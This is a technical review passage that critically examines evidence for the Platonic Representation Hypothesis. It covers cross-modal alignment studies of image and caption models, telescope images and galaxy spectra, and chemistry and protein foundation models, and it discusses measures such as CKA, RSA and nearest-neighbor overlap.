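Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also tested pretrained image and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring alignment by the overlap of ten nearest neighbors. In the preprint, they deleted a growing share of the caption characters and replaced a growing share of the pixels with random values that had the same mean and variance as the original picture. The highest alignment fell as the damage increased. At 5% damage, language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, but this was no longer true by 25%.

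However, damaging a caption is a poor substitute for adding information that the picture lacks. Deleting characters removes information that the caption and picture shared, but it adds nothing new about the scene. Garbled text is also unlike most of a language model's training data, so the model may process it badly even where a person could still understand it.

The published version replaces this test with another. The language model GPT-4 rewrote each caption in ten steps, from 10% to 100% different in meaning, while the pictures stayed the same. The highest alignment tended to fall as the captions changed more, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 for all five families of image models. Better language models still tended to align better with DINOv2, but their advantage shrank with more rewriting. The slope of that relationship fell from 0.112 at 10% rewriting to 0.024 at 90%, while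 its rank correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.61.

These captions are fluent, but many contradict the picture. In the example that Tjandrasuwita and colleagues gave GPT-4, a setting sun becomes a rising one. By the last step, the caption describes a different scene, so the picture and caption are almost as mismatched as after a random shuffle, and alignment would have to fall. A better test of unique information would add true facts that the picture doesn't show, such as the year a building opened.

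### Digits, emotions, humor and sarcasm

For tasks with labels, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained 30 networks on each modality, using one to ten layers and three starting points for each depth. They measured how closely each network aligned with the best network for another modality, then correlated this alignment with the network's performance. One dataset pairs handwritten with spoken digits. The others consist of video clips, with separate networks for the images, the sound and the words. For the clips, the table gives the range over all pairs of modalities.

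| Task | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (images, sound) | 0.944, 0.974 | 0.887, 0.723 |
| Emotion and sentiment in online videos (MOSEI) | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.64 to −0.09 |
| Sentiment in opinion videos (MOSI) | −0.37 to 0.29 | −0.41 to 0.40 |
| Humor in TED talks (UR-FUNNY) | −0.38 to 0.35 | −0.37 to 0.28 |
| Sarcasm in television shows (MUStARD) | 0.01 to 0.53 | 0.02 to 0.44 |

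Tjandrasuwita and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundancy. Either a picture or a recording is enough to identify a digit, whereas judging sentiment often requires information found only in the words. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The digit dataset has 55,000 training examples, while the sarcasm dataset has 690 clips in total. With 30 networks, correlations beyond ±0.36 occur by chance about one time in twenty. Many of the correlations for the video clips are therefore indistinguishable from zero.

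The digit result is also weaker evidence of shared cues than it might seem. The images and recordings come from two unrelated collections, and the dataset pairs each handwritten 7 with some recording of a spoken 7, so the two have only the digit in common. Re-pairing samples within each class would not change the similarity on average, so all of it comes from the labels. A more accurate network has features that follow the digit more closely, which also makes them more like those of any other accurate network. Networks that use unrelated cues could therefore have correlations as high as 0.944 and 0.974.

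The relationship between alignment and performance can still be useful in practice. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues measured it for movie genres, using posters and plot summaries, and then fine-tuned CLIP, a pair of image and text networks trained to align with each other. They varied how strongly the fine-tuning rewarded alignment. A stronger reward generally improved classification for four genres where better-aligned networks had clearly performed better, but it made little difference or worsened classification for six genres where the relationship was weaker or negative.

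### What training rewards

In the artificial data, a network that ignored its unique features would lose accuracy, so the labels rewarded keeping them. Other training methods encourage a network to discard such features. Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, studied networks that learn to recognize altered copies of the same sample. An image network, for example, receives cropped or flipped copies of a photograph and has to tell them from copies of other photographs. The loss for one sample is

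−log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sₖ/τ))],

where s⁺ is the dot product between the features of the two copies, the sₖ are the dot products with other samples, and τ is the temperature. The loss is low when copies of one sample have similar features and different samples don't.

Their theory, like the artificial data, divides each input into common and unique content. It assumes that altering a sample replaces all of its unique content at random but preserves some of the common content. A network that recognizes altered copies must then rely on the common content. Mashiah and colleagues prove that

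CKA ≥ cos(θ₁ + θ₂),

where each angle depends on one network's own loss and shrinks to zero as that loss does. (They use a version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbors.) If both angles are 20 degrees, CKA must be at least 0.77. At 45 degrees each, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. A second theorem gives an upper limit on CKA that falls as either network's loss rises.

The assumption about altered copies is hard to meet. With the phone sensors, an engineer would have to randomize the motor's field in every magnetometer recording, which requires knowing in advance what the accelerometer cannot detect. Cropping and flipping a photograph randomizes its framing but leaves unchanged much else that might not appear in a caption.

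Mashiah and colleagues tested the theory on photographs with captions. They separately trained two image networks and two text networks, one of each kind to minimize its loss and the other to maximize it. A language model wrote five rewordings of each caption to serve as the altered copies. Only the image and text networks that minimized their losses became more aligned with each other, while alignment stayed near chance for every other combination. This agrees with both theorems, but training a network to do as badly as possible is an extreme case that gives little evidence about ordinary networks that have learned their task only moderately well.

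They also trained image networks to label the objects in the photographs. These networks aligned less with two existing text networks than the one trained on altered copies did. One possible reason is that captions describe more than which objects are present, and a network trained only on object labels can discard the rest. But the text networks never trained on those labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much training two networks on the same labels increases their alignment.

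Together with the results on artificial data, this suggests that information found in only one input makes two networks learn different things mainly when using it helps with their training task. Detecting a motor helps a magnetometer network predict transport labels, so the phone networks resemble the networks trained on artificial data more than the networks trained on altered copies.

Two other studies control the content of the inputs but train the networks to agree. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reuses the nine levels of redundancy from the artificial data to study how strongly to enforce agreement. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) uses pairs of images that have the same shape but differ in texture and color. One network predicts shape and texture, the other predicts shape and color, and a weight sets how much their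 agreement counts in training. With that weight at zero, these images would test separately trained networks well, since the pairs share only shape and probes could look for shape, texture and color.

### Different sensors on one scene

Studies with real sensors have less of this control. *M3GD* (2026), a paper about a system for generating new views of a scene, compares separately trained encoders for camera images and for lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It projects the lidar features into the camera's view, so that each grid cell holds features from both sensors for the same part of the scene, and compares them using CKA, SVCCA and nearest neighbors. The encoders process the same scene, but they differ in architecture and training as well as in sensor. Neighboring cells also tend to have similar data in both sensors, which can raise similarity even if the encoders detect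 different things.

Differences in architecture could have a large effect on how much networks differ. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. In five simulated control tasks, the networks had the same kind of sensor and the same training objective, but received their input from different frozen image encoders. Those with transformer encoders grew more alike during training, while the one with a ResNet, an older kind of image network, diverged from them. If a study changes both the sensor and the architecture, we therefore can't tell which one made the networks differ.

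Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, tested similarity differently, on pairs that include ordinary and thermal images. Their method aligns two networks' features without using any information about which samples belong together. It groups each network's samples into 30 clusters, matches the clusters to maximize CKA, and then refines a rotation from one set of features to the other. If this brings true partners close together, the two geometries must already have had something in common. For images and captions, on average about 15% of the candidates were closer than the true partner, compared with 50% by chance. The method worked better when CKA on the true pairs was higher. However, it recovers only coarse structure, and the networks again differ in more than their sensors.

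*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes generating images, sounds and text from a single simulated world whose factors are known. For the phone sensors, one could simulate journeys with a known speed, amount of shaking and distance from the motor, and calculate what each sensor would record. One could then train identical networks on the same labels, each using a different sensor. Probes would show which factors each network encodes, and removing one factor at a time from the simulation would show which factors each network relies on.

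## Models shown the same object through different scientific instruments

In astronomy, different telescopes photograph the same galaxies, and researchers can match the images by sky position alone. Astronomers have also estimated the distances, stellar masses and star formation rates of many of these galaxies. Researchers can probe networks for these properties even if the networks never trained on them, so shared labels can't explain any similarity they find. However, researchers can't fully control what two telescopes have in common, as they could in a simulation.

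### Four views of the same galaxies

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used this material to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *The Platonic Universe*, a UniverseTBD collaboration study that they have since revised. Their reference instrument is Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on an 8.2-meter ground-based telescope that takes optical images (in visible light and slightly beyond). They paired its images with three other kinds of data, treating two recordings as the same galaxy if their positions were within one arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree) of each other.

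| Paired with HSC | What it records | Matched galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys | Optical images from the ground, slightly blurrier than HSC's | 102,000 |
| James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) | Infrared images from space | 1,670 |
| Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) | Spectra, which show a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength | 18,600 |

Most image networks are built for red, green and blue channels, so Borrell and colleagues filled the three channels with images taken through three different filters. For JWST, all three filters let through infrared light. The researchers also cropped the images from each telescope to the same small patch of sky.

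The physical facts come from another 45,000 galaxies that both HSC and JWST had photographed. The facts are redshift (how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, which indicates its distance), stellar mass, and specific star-formation rate (the rate at which a galaxy forms stars divided by its stellar mass). Astronomers estimated all three by fitting model galaxies to each galaxy's brightness, measured through many filters. These estimates don't depend on any of the networks tested, but they come partly from JWST and ground-based images, so they aren't fully independent of the pictures.

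### Reading physics from frozen networks

Borrell and colleagues tested eleven families of pretrained networks, ten for images and one for spectra, with about 15 million to 28 billion parameters. AstroPT was the only image family trained mainly on galaxies. The others had learned from everyday photographs, videos or pictures with text. The researchers froze all the networks and fitted linear probes to their features.

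They scored the probes with R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. These are the scores for three of the 31 image networks:

| Network | Images from | Redshift | Stellar mass | Specific star-formation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE Base | HSC | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
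| | JWST | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| AstroPT Large | HSC | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| | JWST | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| V-JEPA 2 Giant | HSC | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| | JWST | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |

With all 31 networks, the JWST images gave better estimates of stellar mass and the HSC images gave better estimates of star formation. Astronomers would expect this, because most of a galaxy's near-infrared light comes from small, long-lived stars, which make up much of its mass. Young stars give off more of their light at the shorter wavelengths that HSC records. Since each comparison used the same network, the difference must come from the images. The two telescopes still supply much of the same information about a galaxy.

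Using one network for both telescopes is also the main limitation of this work. **Most of the image comparisons test how one frozen network represents two pictures of the same galaxy, not whether networks trained on different sensors learn the same information.** A network that had learned nothing about galaxies could still give two similar pictures similar features. By contrast, the phone experiment trained a separate network for each sensor.

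Networks with better HSC scores also tended to have better JWST scores. Borrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks represent the galaxies themselves rather than features of one instrument's images. But a network that extracts more detail from any picture would score better on images from both telescopes, even if it used different cues for each.

Borrell and colleagues also compared the directions of the three probes in each network's feature space. The directions for mass and redshift were related in a similar way across networks, which they attribute mainly to how telescopes select galaxies. Distant galaxies look faint, so only the bright, and therefore massive, ones enter the sample. A redshift probe may therefore partly measure mass.

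### Neighbor overlap and probe accuracy

Borrell and colleagues next measured how similarly each network arranged the galaxies in HSC images and in the other data. They used neighbor overlap with ten neighbors and CKA, both calibrated by shuffling. For the spectra, they compared each image network with Specformer, a network for galaxy spectra. The scores covered these ranges:

| HSC images compared with | Neighbor overlap | CKA |
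|---|---|---|
| JWST images | 7.0% to 15.9% | 15% to 62% |
| Legacy Survey images | 0.6% to 3.8% | 32% to 95% |
| DESI spectra | 0.5% to 1.4% | 16% to 46% |

The overlaps in different rows aren't comparable because the samples differ in size. Among 102,000 galaxies, a galaxy's ten nearest neighbors are much more similar to it than among 1,670, and it is harder for two networks to pick the same ten. The low overlap for the Legacy Survey therefore doesn't mean that its images resemble HSC's less than JWST's do. The 1% overlap for spectra means that the two networks have only one neighbor in common for every ten galaxies, but this is still about 19 times what chance would produce.

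Within a family, networks whose probes predicted physical properties better also had higher overlap. An increase of 0.1 in R² was associated with about 6.3 percentage points more overlap between HSC and JWST images, 1.9 points more between HSC and Legacy images, and 0.45 points more between HSC images and spectra. CKA had no significant trend with R² for either pair of image surveys, and a borderline one for HSC images and spectra. Comparisons between different networks on the same images showed the same difference between overlap and CKA. Borrell and colleagues conclude that better networks become more similar in which galaxies they place close together, but not in how they arrange galaxies overall, as the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis predicts.

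The overall arrangements can still be related even though CKA shows no trend. The ViT-MAE networks had the highest CKA between HSC and Legacy images, about 95%, although their physics probes were among the worst. Large directions of variation dominate CKA, and in these networks they could be simple image properties, such as brightness, that both surveys record well. A network could then have high CKA without representing much else about the galaxy.

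To test whether physical information contributes to the similarity, Borrell and colleagues took 21 pairs of image networks and removed the feature directions that the three probes used. Neighbor overlap on HSC images fell by 7% of its original value on average, and CKA fell by 21%. Removing equally many random directions left CKA unchanged and slightly raised the overlap. However, the probe directions probably account for more of the features' variance than random ones, which alone could explain the drop in CKA. Removing other directions with equally large variance would be a fairer control. Because 93% of the overlap remained, most of it did not come from the information the three probes used.

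### Did the spectral network train with images?

Only the comparison with spectra involves two separately trained networks with different kinds of input, assuming Specformer didn't learn from images. Borrell and colleagues describe its training as contrastive in one table, which would suggest joint training, but elsewhere write that it was trained only on spectra.

Parker, Lanusse and colleagues introduced Specformer in *AstroCLIP* (2023), where they trained their system in two steps. They first trained one network to fill in hidden stretches of each spectrum and, separately, another on galaxy images. They then trained the two networks together to give matching features to the same galaxy. The version that Borrell and colleagues list is most likely the spectrum network from the first step, which had no access to images. They list Polymathic AI's *specformer*, which Hugging Face hosts separately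 from the jointly trained model, and *OmniSpectra* (2026) also describes Specformer as AstroCLIP's single-modality encoder.

Parker and colleagues also measured what small predictors could read from the two networks before joint training. For comparison, they trained another small predictor on just three numbers per galaxy, its brightness through three filters. The table gives R²:

| Input | Stellar mass | Share of heavy elements | Age | Specific star-formation rate |
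|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Spectrum network | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Three brightness values | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Both networks encode all four facts to some degree, but the spectrum network encodes them more precisely. Joint training lowered the spectrum network's scores for every fact except stellar mass, to 0.58, 0.43 and 0.64, so the network lost some of the information unique to spectra.

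The last row also affects how to interpret the overlap between images and spectra. Borrell and colleagues argue that the two have almost no low-level statistics in common, so any alignment must come from shared physical content. But a galaxy's brightness through one filter is roughly its spectrum added up over the wavelengths the filter lets through, and three such sums predict the four facts almost as well as the image network does. Specformer's input also includes each spectrum's average brightness. The two networks could therefore share some neighbors just because both encode overall brightness and color.

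The link between this overlap and probe accuracy is also fragile because it depends heavily on PaliGemma, a family of models that process images and text. The largest PaliGemma model had lower probe accuracy and less than half the overlap of the smaller ones. Excluding PaliGemma's three models from the published scores cuts the slope for spectra to a third of its original value, and chance would produce a slope that large about one time in eight. For JWST images, the slope falls by only a sixth and remains significant. The evidence that better networks arrange galaxies more consistently is therefore much stronger when one network processes both inputs than when each input has its own separately trained network.

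The comparison between AstroPT and Specformer is the closest to the phone experiment, since AstroPT was trained on galaxy images and Specformer on galaxy spectra. AstroPT's three versions had a CKA of 44% to 46% with Specformer, higher than any other image network's, and its two larger versions also had the highest neighbor overlap. Training on galaxies may have helped, but AstroPT also differs from the other families in its architecture and training task.

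### Moving a probe from one telescope to another

If two sets of features encode redshift in the same way, a probe fitted to one should also work on the other. Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, with 36 pretrained image networks and largely the same galaxies. The two studies are not independent, because they share data and several researchers, including Duraphe.

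They first looked for similar geometry at every layer, not just the last. They compared HSC with the Legacy Survey, JWST and DESI spectra for all 36 networks, and with a larger set of JWST images called COSMOS-Web for 31 of them, for 139 comparisons in total. For each, they took the highest neighbor overlap at any layer, using 20 neighbors, and compared it with the highest overlap after each of 9,999 shuffles. All 139 results were significant. Overlap often peaked in the middle of a network and didn't generally increase toward the later layers.

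Further tests on the COSMOS-Web images showed that the overlap depended little on a galaxy's brightness, color or redshift. When Duraphe and colleagues removed from the features everything that these properties could predict linearly, 97% of the overlap remained. Removing the five directions of greatest variance raised the overlap by 28%, while CKA fell by 63%. Together with the 93% that remained in Borrell and colleagues' test, these results suggest that most of the agreement about neighbors comes from properties neither group measured. Some of these could be physical, such as a galaxy's shape, and others could be properties of the picture, such as the angle at which the galaxy appears or a star that appears next to it.

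Duraphe and colleagues tested transfer between two telescopes using 45,000 galaxies and the final features of 31 networks. They fitted a linear probe for redshift to a network's features for one telescope's images, then applied it unchanged to the same network's features for the other telescope's images, using galaxies from a different part of the sky. Probes had an average R² of 0.503 when tested on the telescope they were fitted to. **Every transfer between telescopes had a negative R², with a median of −1.43.** Networks with higher neighbor overlap did not transfer better for redshift, color, brightness, stellar mass or specific star-formation rate.

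An R² of −1.43 means that the probe's squared error was 2.43 times that of always guessing the average redshift. The second telescope's features still contained information about redshift, because a probe fitted to them worked. The failed transfer shows only that the same linear probe doesn't work for both telescopes.

A small example shows how this can happen. Measure redshift in standard deviations, and suppose a network's feature for HSC images equals the redshift exactly, while its feature for JWST images equals the redshift plus 1.56. Both features contain the same information and put the galaxies in the same order with the same distances between them. But a probe fitted to HSC images would be 1.56 too high for every JWST image, and its R² would be

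1 − 1.56² ≈ −1.43.

The size of the failure suggests that something like this occurred. A probe with an R² of 0.5 makes predictions whose variance is about half that of redshift. If its predictions on the other telescope kept the same average and spread but had no relation to redshift, the mean squared error would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 times the variance of redshift, and R² would be −0.5. The median score was far worse, so missing information alone cannot explain it. The predictions were probably also shifted or spread too widely.

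The way the images were prepared may have contributed. The red channel shows light at the edge of the visible range in an HSC picture, but infrared light at about three times that wavelength in a JWST picture. A galaxy that looks reddish in both pictures does so for different reasons, so a probe that learned to estimate redshift from redness in one telescope's pictures would go wrong on the other's. Duraphe and colleagues report only R². The correlation between the transferred predictions and the true redshifts would help settle this, because a constant shift or a change of scale wouldn't affect it. Refitting just the probe's slope and intercept for the second telescope would be another simple test.

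Duraphe and colleagues also tested whether geometry could be used to choose a good layer for transfer. They compared the layer at which it was easiest to find the same galaxy in the other survey with the layer that gave the best physical predictions on a validation set. The layer chosen by matching galaxies did worse in all eight cases. The loss in R² was only 0.06 when they transferred a probe for color from HSC to the Legacy Survey. Both are optical surveys with the same kinds of filters, so color has nearly the same meaning in each. The loss was 3.62 when they transferred a probe for galaxy size from HSC to JWST.

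None of these transfers involved Specformer. A probe fitted to one network can't be applied directly to another, because their features differ in number and order. Duraphe and colleagues instead used CCA to fit a common 64-dimensional space for images and spectra, then searched it for each galaxy's partner among about 4,000 candidates. The search did about as well as if the true partner had always ranked 26th, which is about 17 times better than chance. They had no physical labels for this test, so it doesn't show whether physical facts carry over.

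### How the two studies fit together

The main results of the two studies are compatible because they concern different properties of the networks. Borrell and colleagues found that networks whose features make physical properties easier to read out also give a galaxy more similar neighbors when the telescope changes. Duraphe and colleagues found that this similarity doesn't determine where in the feature space a physical fact is encoded. Two maps can place the same towns next to each other even if one is rotated and rescaled, but a rule such as "farther up means farther north" will work on only one of them.

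The two studies disagree more directly about whether larger networks align more. Borrell and colleagues compared each network with the next larger one in its family, and overlap rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons. Duraphe and colleagues found no stronger alignment in larger networks after accounting for survey, network family and feature width. At the last layer, alignment was if anything slightly weaker in larger networks.

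Part of the disagreement comes from which comparisons Borrell and colleagues counted. In 33 of their 96 comparisons, both networks received images from the same telescope, so these provide no evidence about different instruments. In the other 63, overlap with HSC rose with network size in 15 of 21 cases for JWST images, 13 of 21 for Legacy images and 10 of 21 for spectra. The result for spectra is about what chance would produce. Borrell and colleagues also treated all 96 comparisons as independent in their significance test, although many of them involve the same networks.

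Whether a larger network becomes more like others depends on what it is trained to do and which part of it grows. The smaller DINOv3 networks were trained to imitate the largest one. On JWST images, neighbor overlap with that teacher rose from 28% for the smallest student to 41% for the largest, while average overlap with other families fell from 23% to 16%. PaliGemma's larger versions have a bigger language component but the same image component, and the largest of the three was the worst at encoding galaxy physics.

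### Molecules, materials and proteins

Chemistry has more networks that were trained separately on different inputs. Chemists can describe a molecule as a string of characters that lists its atoms and bonds, or as a set of three-dimensional coordinates, and researchers have trained many networks on each format. These formats are descriptions rather than sensor readings, but researchers can still ask whether networks trained on different formats learn the same information.

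Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some take in strings or coordinates, others take in the sequence or the structure of a protein, and a few are general language models. They sampled up to 50,000 structures from each of several datasets and compared the models' last hidden layers using four measures:

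- a local version of CKA that counts only pairs of samples that are among each other's 25 nearest neighbors in both models,
- distance correlation, which compares all distances between samples,
- intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that can describe how a model's features vary,
- information imbalance, which tests whether the nearest neighbors in one model are also close in the other. It is near 0 if they are and near 1 if they are no closer than random samples.

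Models with the same input format were the most alike, but string models and coordinate models also matched to some extent. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small molecules, which are close to their most stable shapes. The list of bonds therefore nearly determines the coordinates, and both formats contain almost the same information. As in the experiments on artificial data, models could still be similar when their inputs differed only in form.

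The input format still mattered. General language models had representations similar to those of the string models when they received molecules as strings. When one received the same kind of molecule as a printed list of coordinates, its representations were close to noise. The coordinates contain at least as much information about the molecule, but the language model evidently couldn't use that information.

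For proteins, sequence models and structure models matched almost twice as well as the best string and coordinate models did for small molecules. This could be because a protein's sequence largely determines how it folds. But some of the similarity may come from joint training, since the comparison includes ESM3 and ProstT5, which handle both formats and each appear once as a sequence model and once as a structure model.

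Edamadaka and colleagues also report that the lower a materials model's error in predicting a material's energy, the more its features resembled those of the best model, UMA Medium. All the models in this comparison take coordinates as input, so the trend doesn't show that models with different input formats learn similar features.

Training data could also explain much of this trend. UMA Medium was trained partly on OMat24, the collection of materials that Edamadaka and colleagues used for the test. Other models trained on OMat24 would probably both predict its energies well and resemble UMA. Edamadaka and colleagues found that on familiar materials, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture. For small molecules, they also found an exception to the trend, MACE-OFF, which predicted energies accurately but had little in common with the other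 accurate models.

### Similar representations of unfamiliar structures

The last test used large and unusual molecules that differed from most of the models' training data. The models made much larger errors on these molecules, yet their representations became more alike as measured by information imbalance and distance correlation. Only the local version of CKA indicated less similarity than on familiar materials. The models now grouped by architecture rather than by training data.

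Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a collapse, in which nearly all the models keep the same limited information and leave out details they would need. For example, if every model represented only a molecule's size and the elements in it, they would agree closely on which molecules were alike, but none could predict how a change in a molecule's shape affects its energy. On familiar materials, by contrast, weak models differed both from the accurate models and from one another.

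Intrinsic dimension can't distinguish these cases. It was about 5 for the small molecules and about 10 for the unusual ones, and it varied little between models. But two models can each use ten variables and have none in common. A high similarity score should be reported with an accuracy score, especially for unfamiliar inputs, because networks can be similar in what they fail to represent.

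## Image models and language models compared

Most of the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about image networks and language models. These differ much more than the phone networks, which differed only in their sensor. An image network might learn to recognize altered copies of a photograph, while a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. They share no labels, so shared labels can't explain a resemblance between them. But a difference between them could come from the architecture or the training task as easily as from the input.

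Images and captions are also paired differently from sensor recordings. An accelerometer and a magnetometer record a train ride independently, whereas a person writes a caption after looking at the picture. The caption names the objects people notice, leaves out most of the visual detail, and sometimes adds a fact the picture doesn't show, such as the name of a town. This should make agreement about kinds of objects easier to find than it would be for two sensors, and agreement about details harder.

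### The original measurement

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the pictures' captions to separately trained language models. They measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbors each pair of networks had in common, and reported the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of networks.

The overlap between image and language models rose almost linearly with how well the language model predicted ordinary web text. Language models that aligned better with the image model DINOv2 also scored higher on tests of common sense and arithmetic. CLIP's image networks, which had learned from captions, aligned with language models more than the other image networks did, but their alignment fell after further training on object labels.

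The overlap was low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135. This means the two models shared an average of 1.35 neighbors out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbors expected by chance.

Huh and colleagues did not expect a perfect match. They point out on their project page that the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, so the text has to be descriptive enough. *Reality and Practice* accepts their observations but not their Platonic reading. It argues that their mathematics concerns only relations within the data, such as which things tend to occur together, and doesn't establish a single reality behind the data.

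### What remained after calibration

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to 204 pairs of image and language models on the same kind of Wikipedia data. The largest models had eight times as many features as there were samples, so chance could have considerably inflated their raw CKA.

Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which items were neighbors but not on how close they were. The results for video and text were similar, although overlap rose with language-model ability only when the video network was large enough.

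This is the evidence for the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis, but the loss of the CKA trend may be partly an artifact, because calibrating the highest score over many layers can penalize larger models. For the first LLaMA family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that this calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict the drop from each model's features alone, without comparing the models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They therefore regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

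*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects on different grounds. It argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison of local with global measures mixed up which items are related with how far apart they are. To test for related items on a global scale, You, Jang and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Agreement on the trees survived calibration and rose with model ability, while agreement on distances was much weaker. However, every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the image and language models' trees, so the trees add little to what neighbor overlap already measures.

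### From a thousand items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues questioned the neighbor overlap. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may be the only one of a car. Its nearest neighbors might then be a truck and a motorcycle, and the nearest captions might describe the same truck and motorcycle, because there are no closer matches. With a million pictures, the image network's nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption that names the same make of car, so the two neighbors differ even though both are sensible.

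To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original items as queries and searched for their neighbors in larger and larger collections, after removing duplicates. This is how the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA changed:

| Items searched | Nearest neighbor only | Ten nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The overlap among 15 million is still far above chance, which is ten in 15 million. But most of the matches Koepke and colleagues inspected in the larger collections were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

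Two image networks, or two language models, overlapped much more, still reaching 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Koepke and colleagues also tried comparing the nearest 1% of each collection instead of a fixed number of neighbors. The overlap between images and text then stayed about the same at every size. Among a million items, this overlap rose with language-model ability when they used 10,000 neighbors, but not when they used ten.

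Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original measurement tested only for broad agreement, and that the neighborhoods Gröger and colleagues call local are broad too. Comparisons of text with video and with sound, in collections of 100,000, showed the same pattern. Schnaus and colleagues interpret the result similarly, as limited fine-grained alignment with some coarser alignment remaining.

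Shi and colleagues reply that the fall at a fixed number of neighbors is at least partly an effect of scale. As with the galaxy surveys, an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a larger collection.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every item has a true position on a line of length 1, and two networks each place it with an independent error of about 0.001. Among 1,000 items, an item's ten nearest neighbors lie within about 0.005 of it. The errors are small compared with that distance, so the networks share roughly 80% of their neighbors. Among a million items, the ten nearest lie within about 0.000005. The errors are now hundreds of times larger than that distance, and the overlap falls to about 0.2%, although the networks haven't changed. Comparing 10,000 neighbors instead of ten would bring the overlap back to roughly 80%.

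This doesn't explain why the overlap declined so little for pairs with the same kind of input. A conjecture by Shi and colleagues suggests a reason. They expect the overlap to stay above zero as a collection grows without limit if both networks give nearly identical items nearly identical features. They expect it to fall to zero if one network separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. Two image networks receive the same pixels, so two nearly identical photographs will probably be close together in both. But two nearly identical photographs of a church can have completely different captions, such as the name of the village and the year of construction, and a language model should give those captions different features.

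The collapse therefore shows that fine neighborhoods in pictures and in their captions don't match, but not how much of the mismatch comes from the networks rather than the data.

Koepke and colleagues also tested collections in which one picture had 11 generated captions, or one prompt had 12 generated pictures. The overlap fell as they added more captions per picture or more pictures per prompt, even when they counted any caption of the right picture as a match. They attribute this fall to the measure rather than the networks. When they set the number of neighbors for each item according to how crowded its surroundings were, the score stayed stable.

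### Longer captions and finer detail

If missing information in the captions were the only problem, better captions should fix it. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They had Google's Gemini model describe each photograph at various lengths, up to 500 words, and compared DINOv2's features for the photographs with 12 language models' features for the descriptions.

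Longer descriptions raised the similarity, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. It then leveled off well below the similarity between two image networks, which Koepke and colleagues use as a ceiling. How far below depended on the measure:

| Measure | Image-language similarity compared with the image-image ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83% to 92% |
| RSA over all photographs | 51% to 58% |
| RSA within each class | 77% to 85% |
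| RSA between class averages | 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar image networks |

The contrast between the first two rows is the main evidence that the networks share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. CKA mostly reflects the largest directions of variation, which in ImageNet probably separate broad groups such as animals and vehicles. RSA is also sensitive to small differences in the arrangement. If two networks both place animals far from vehicles but differ in which animals they place closest together, they will have high CKA and lower RSA.

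Koepke and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only the largest directions of variation in both networks. RSA between images and text peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The smaller directions contain details that image networks share with each other but not with language models. Adding these directions did not lower the similarity between two image networks, as it should have if they were just noise.

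In the last two rows of the table, RSA within classes comes about as close to its ceiling as RSA between class averages does. This suggests that the networks don't disagree mainly about detail within categories. The largest shortfall is in the ranking of all distances, most of which connect photographs from different classes. The networks may disagree most about how an individual photograph relates to other classes, for example whether a dog on a beach belongs near other beach scenes. Averaging each class into one point removes such differences, and so does looking at one class at a time if most of its photographs have similar settings.

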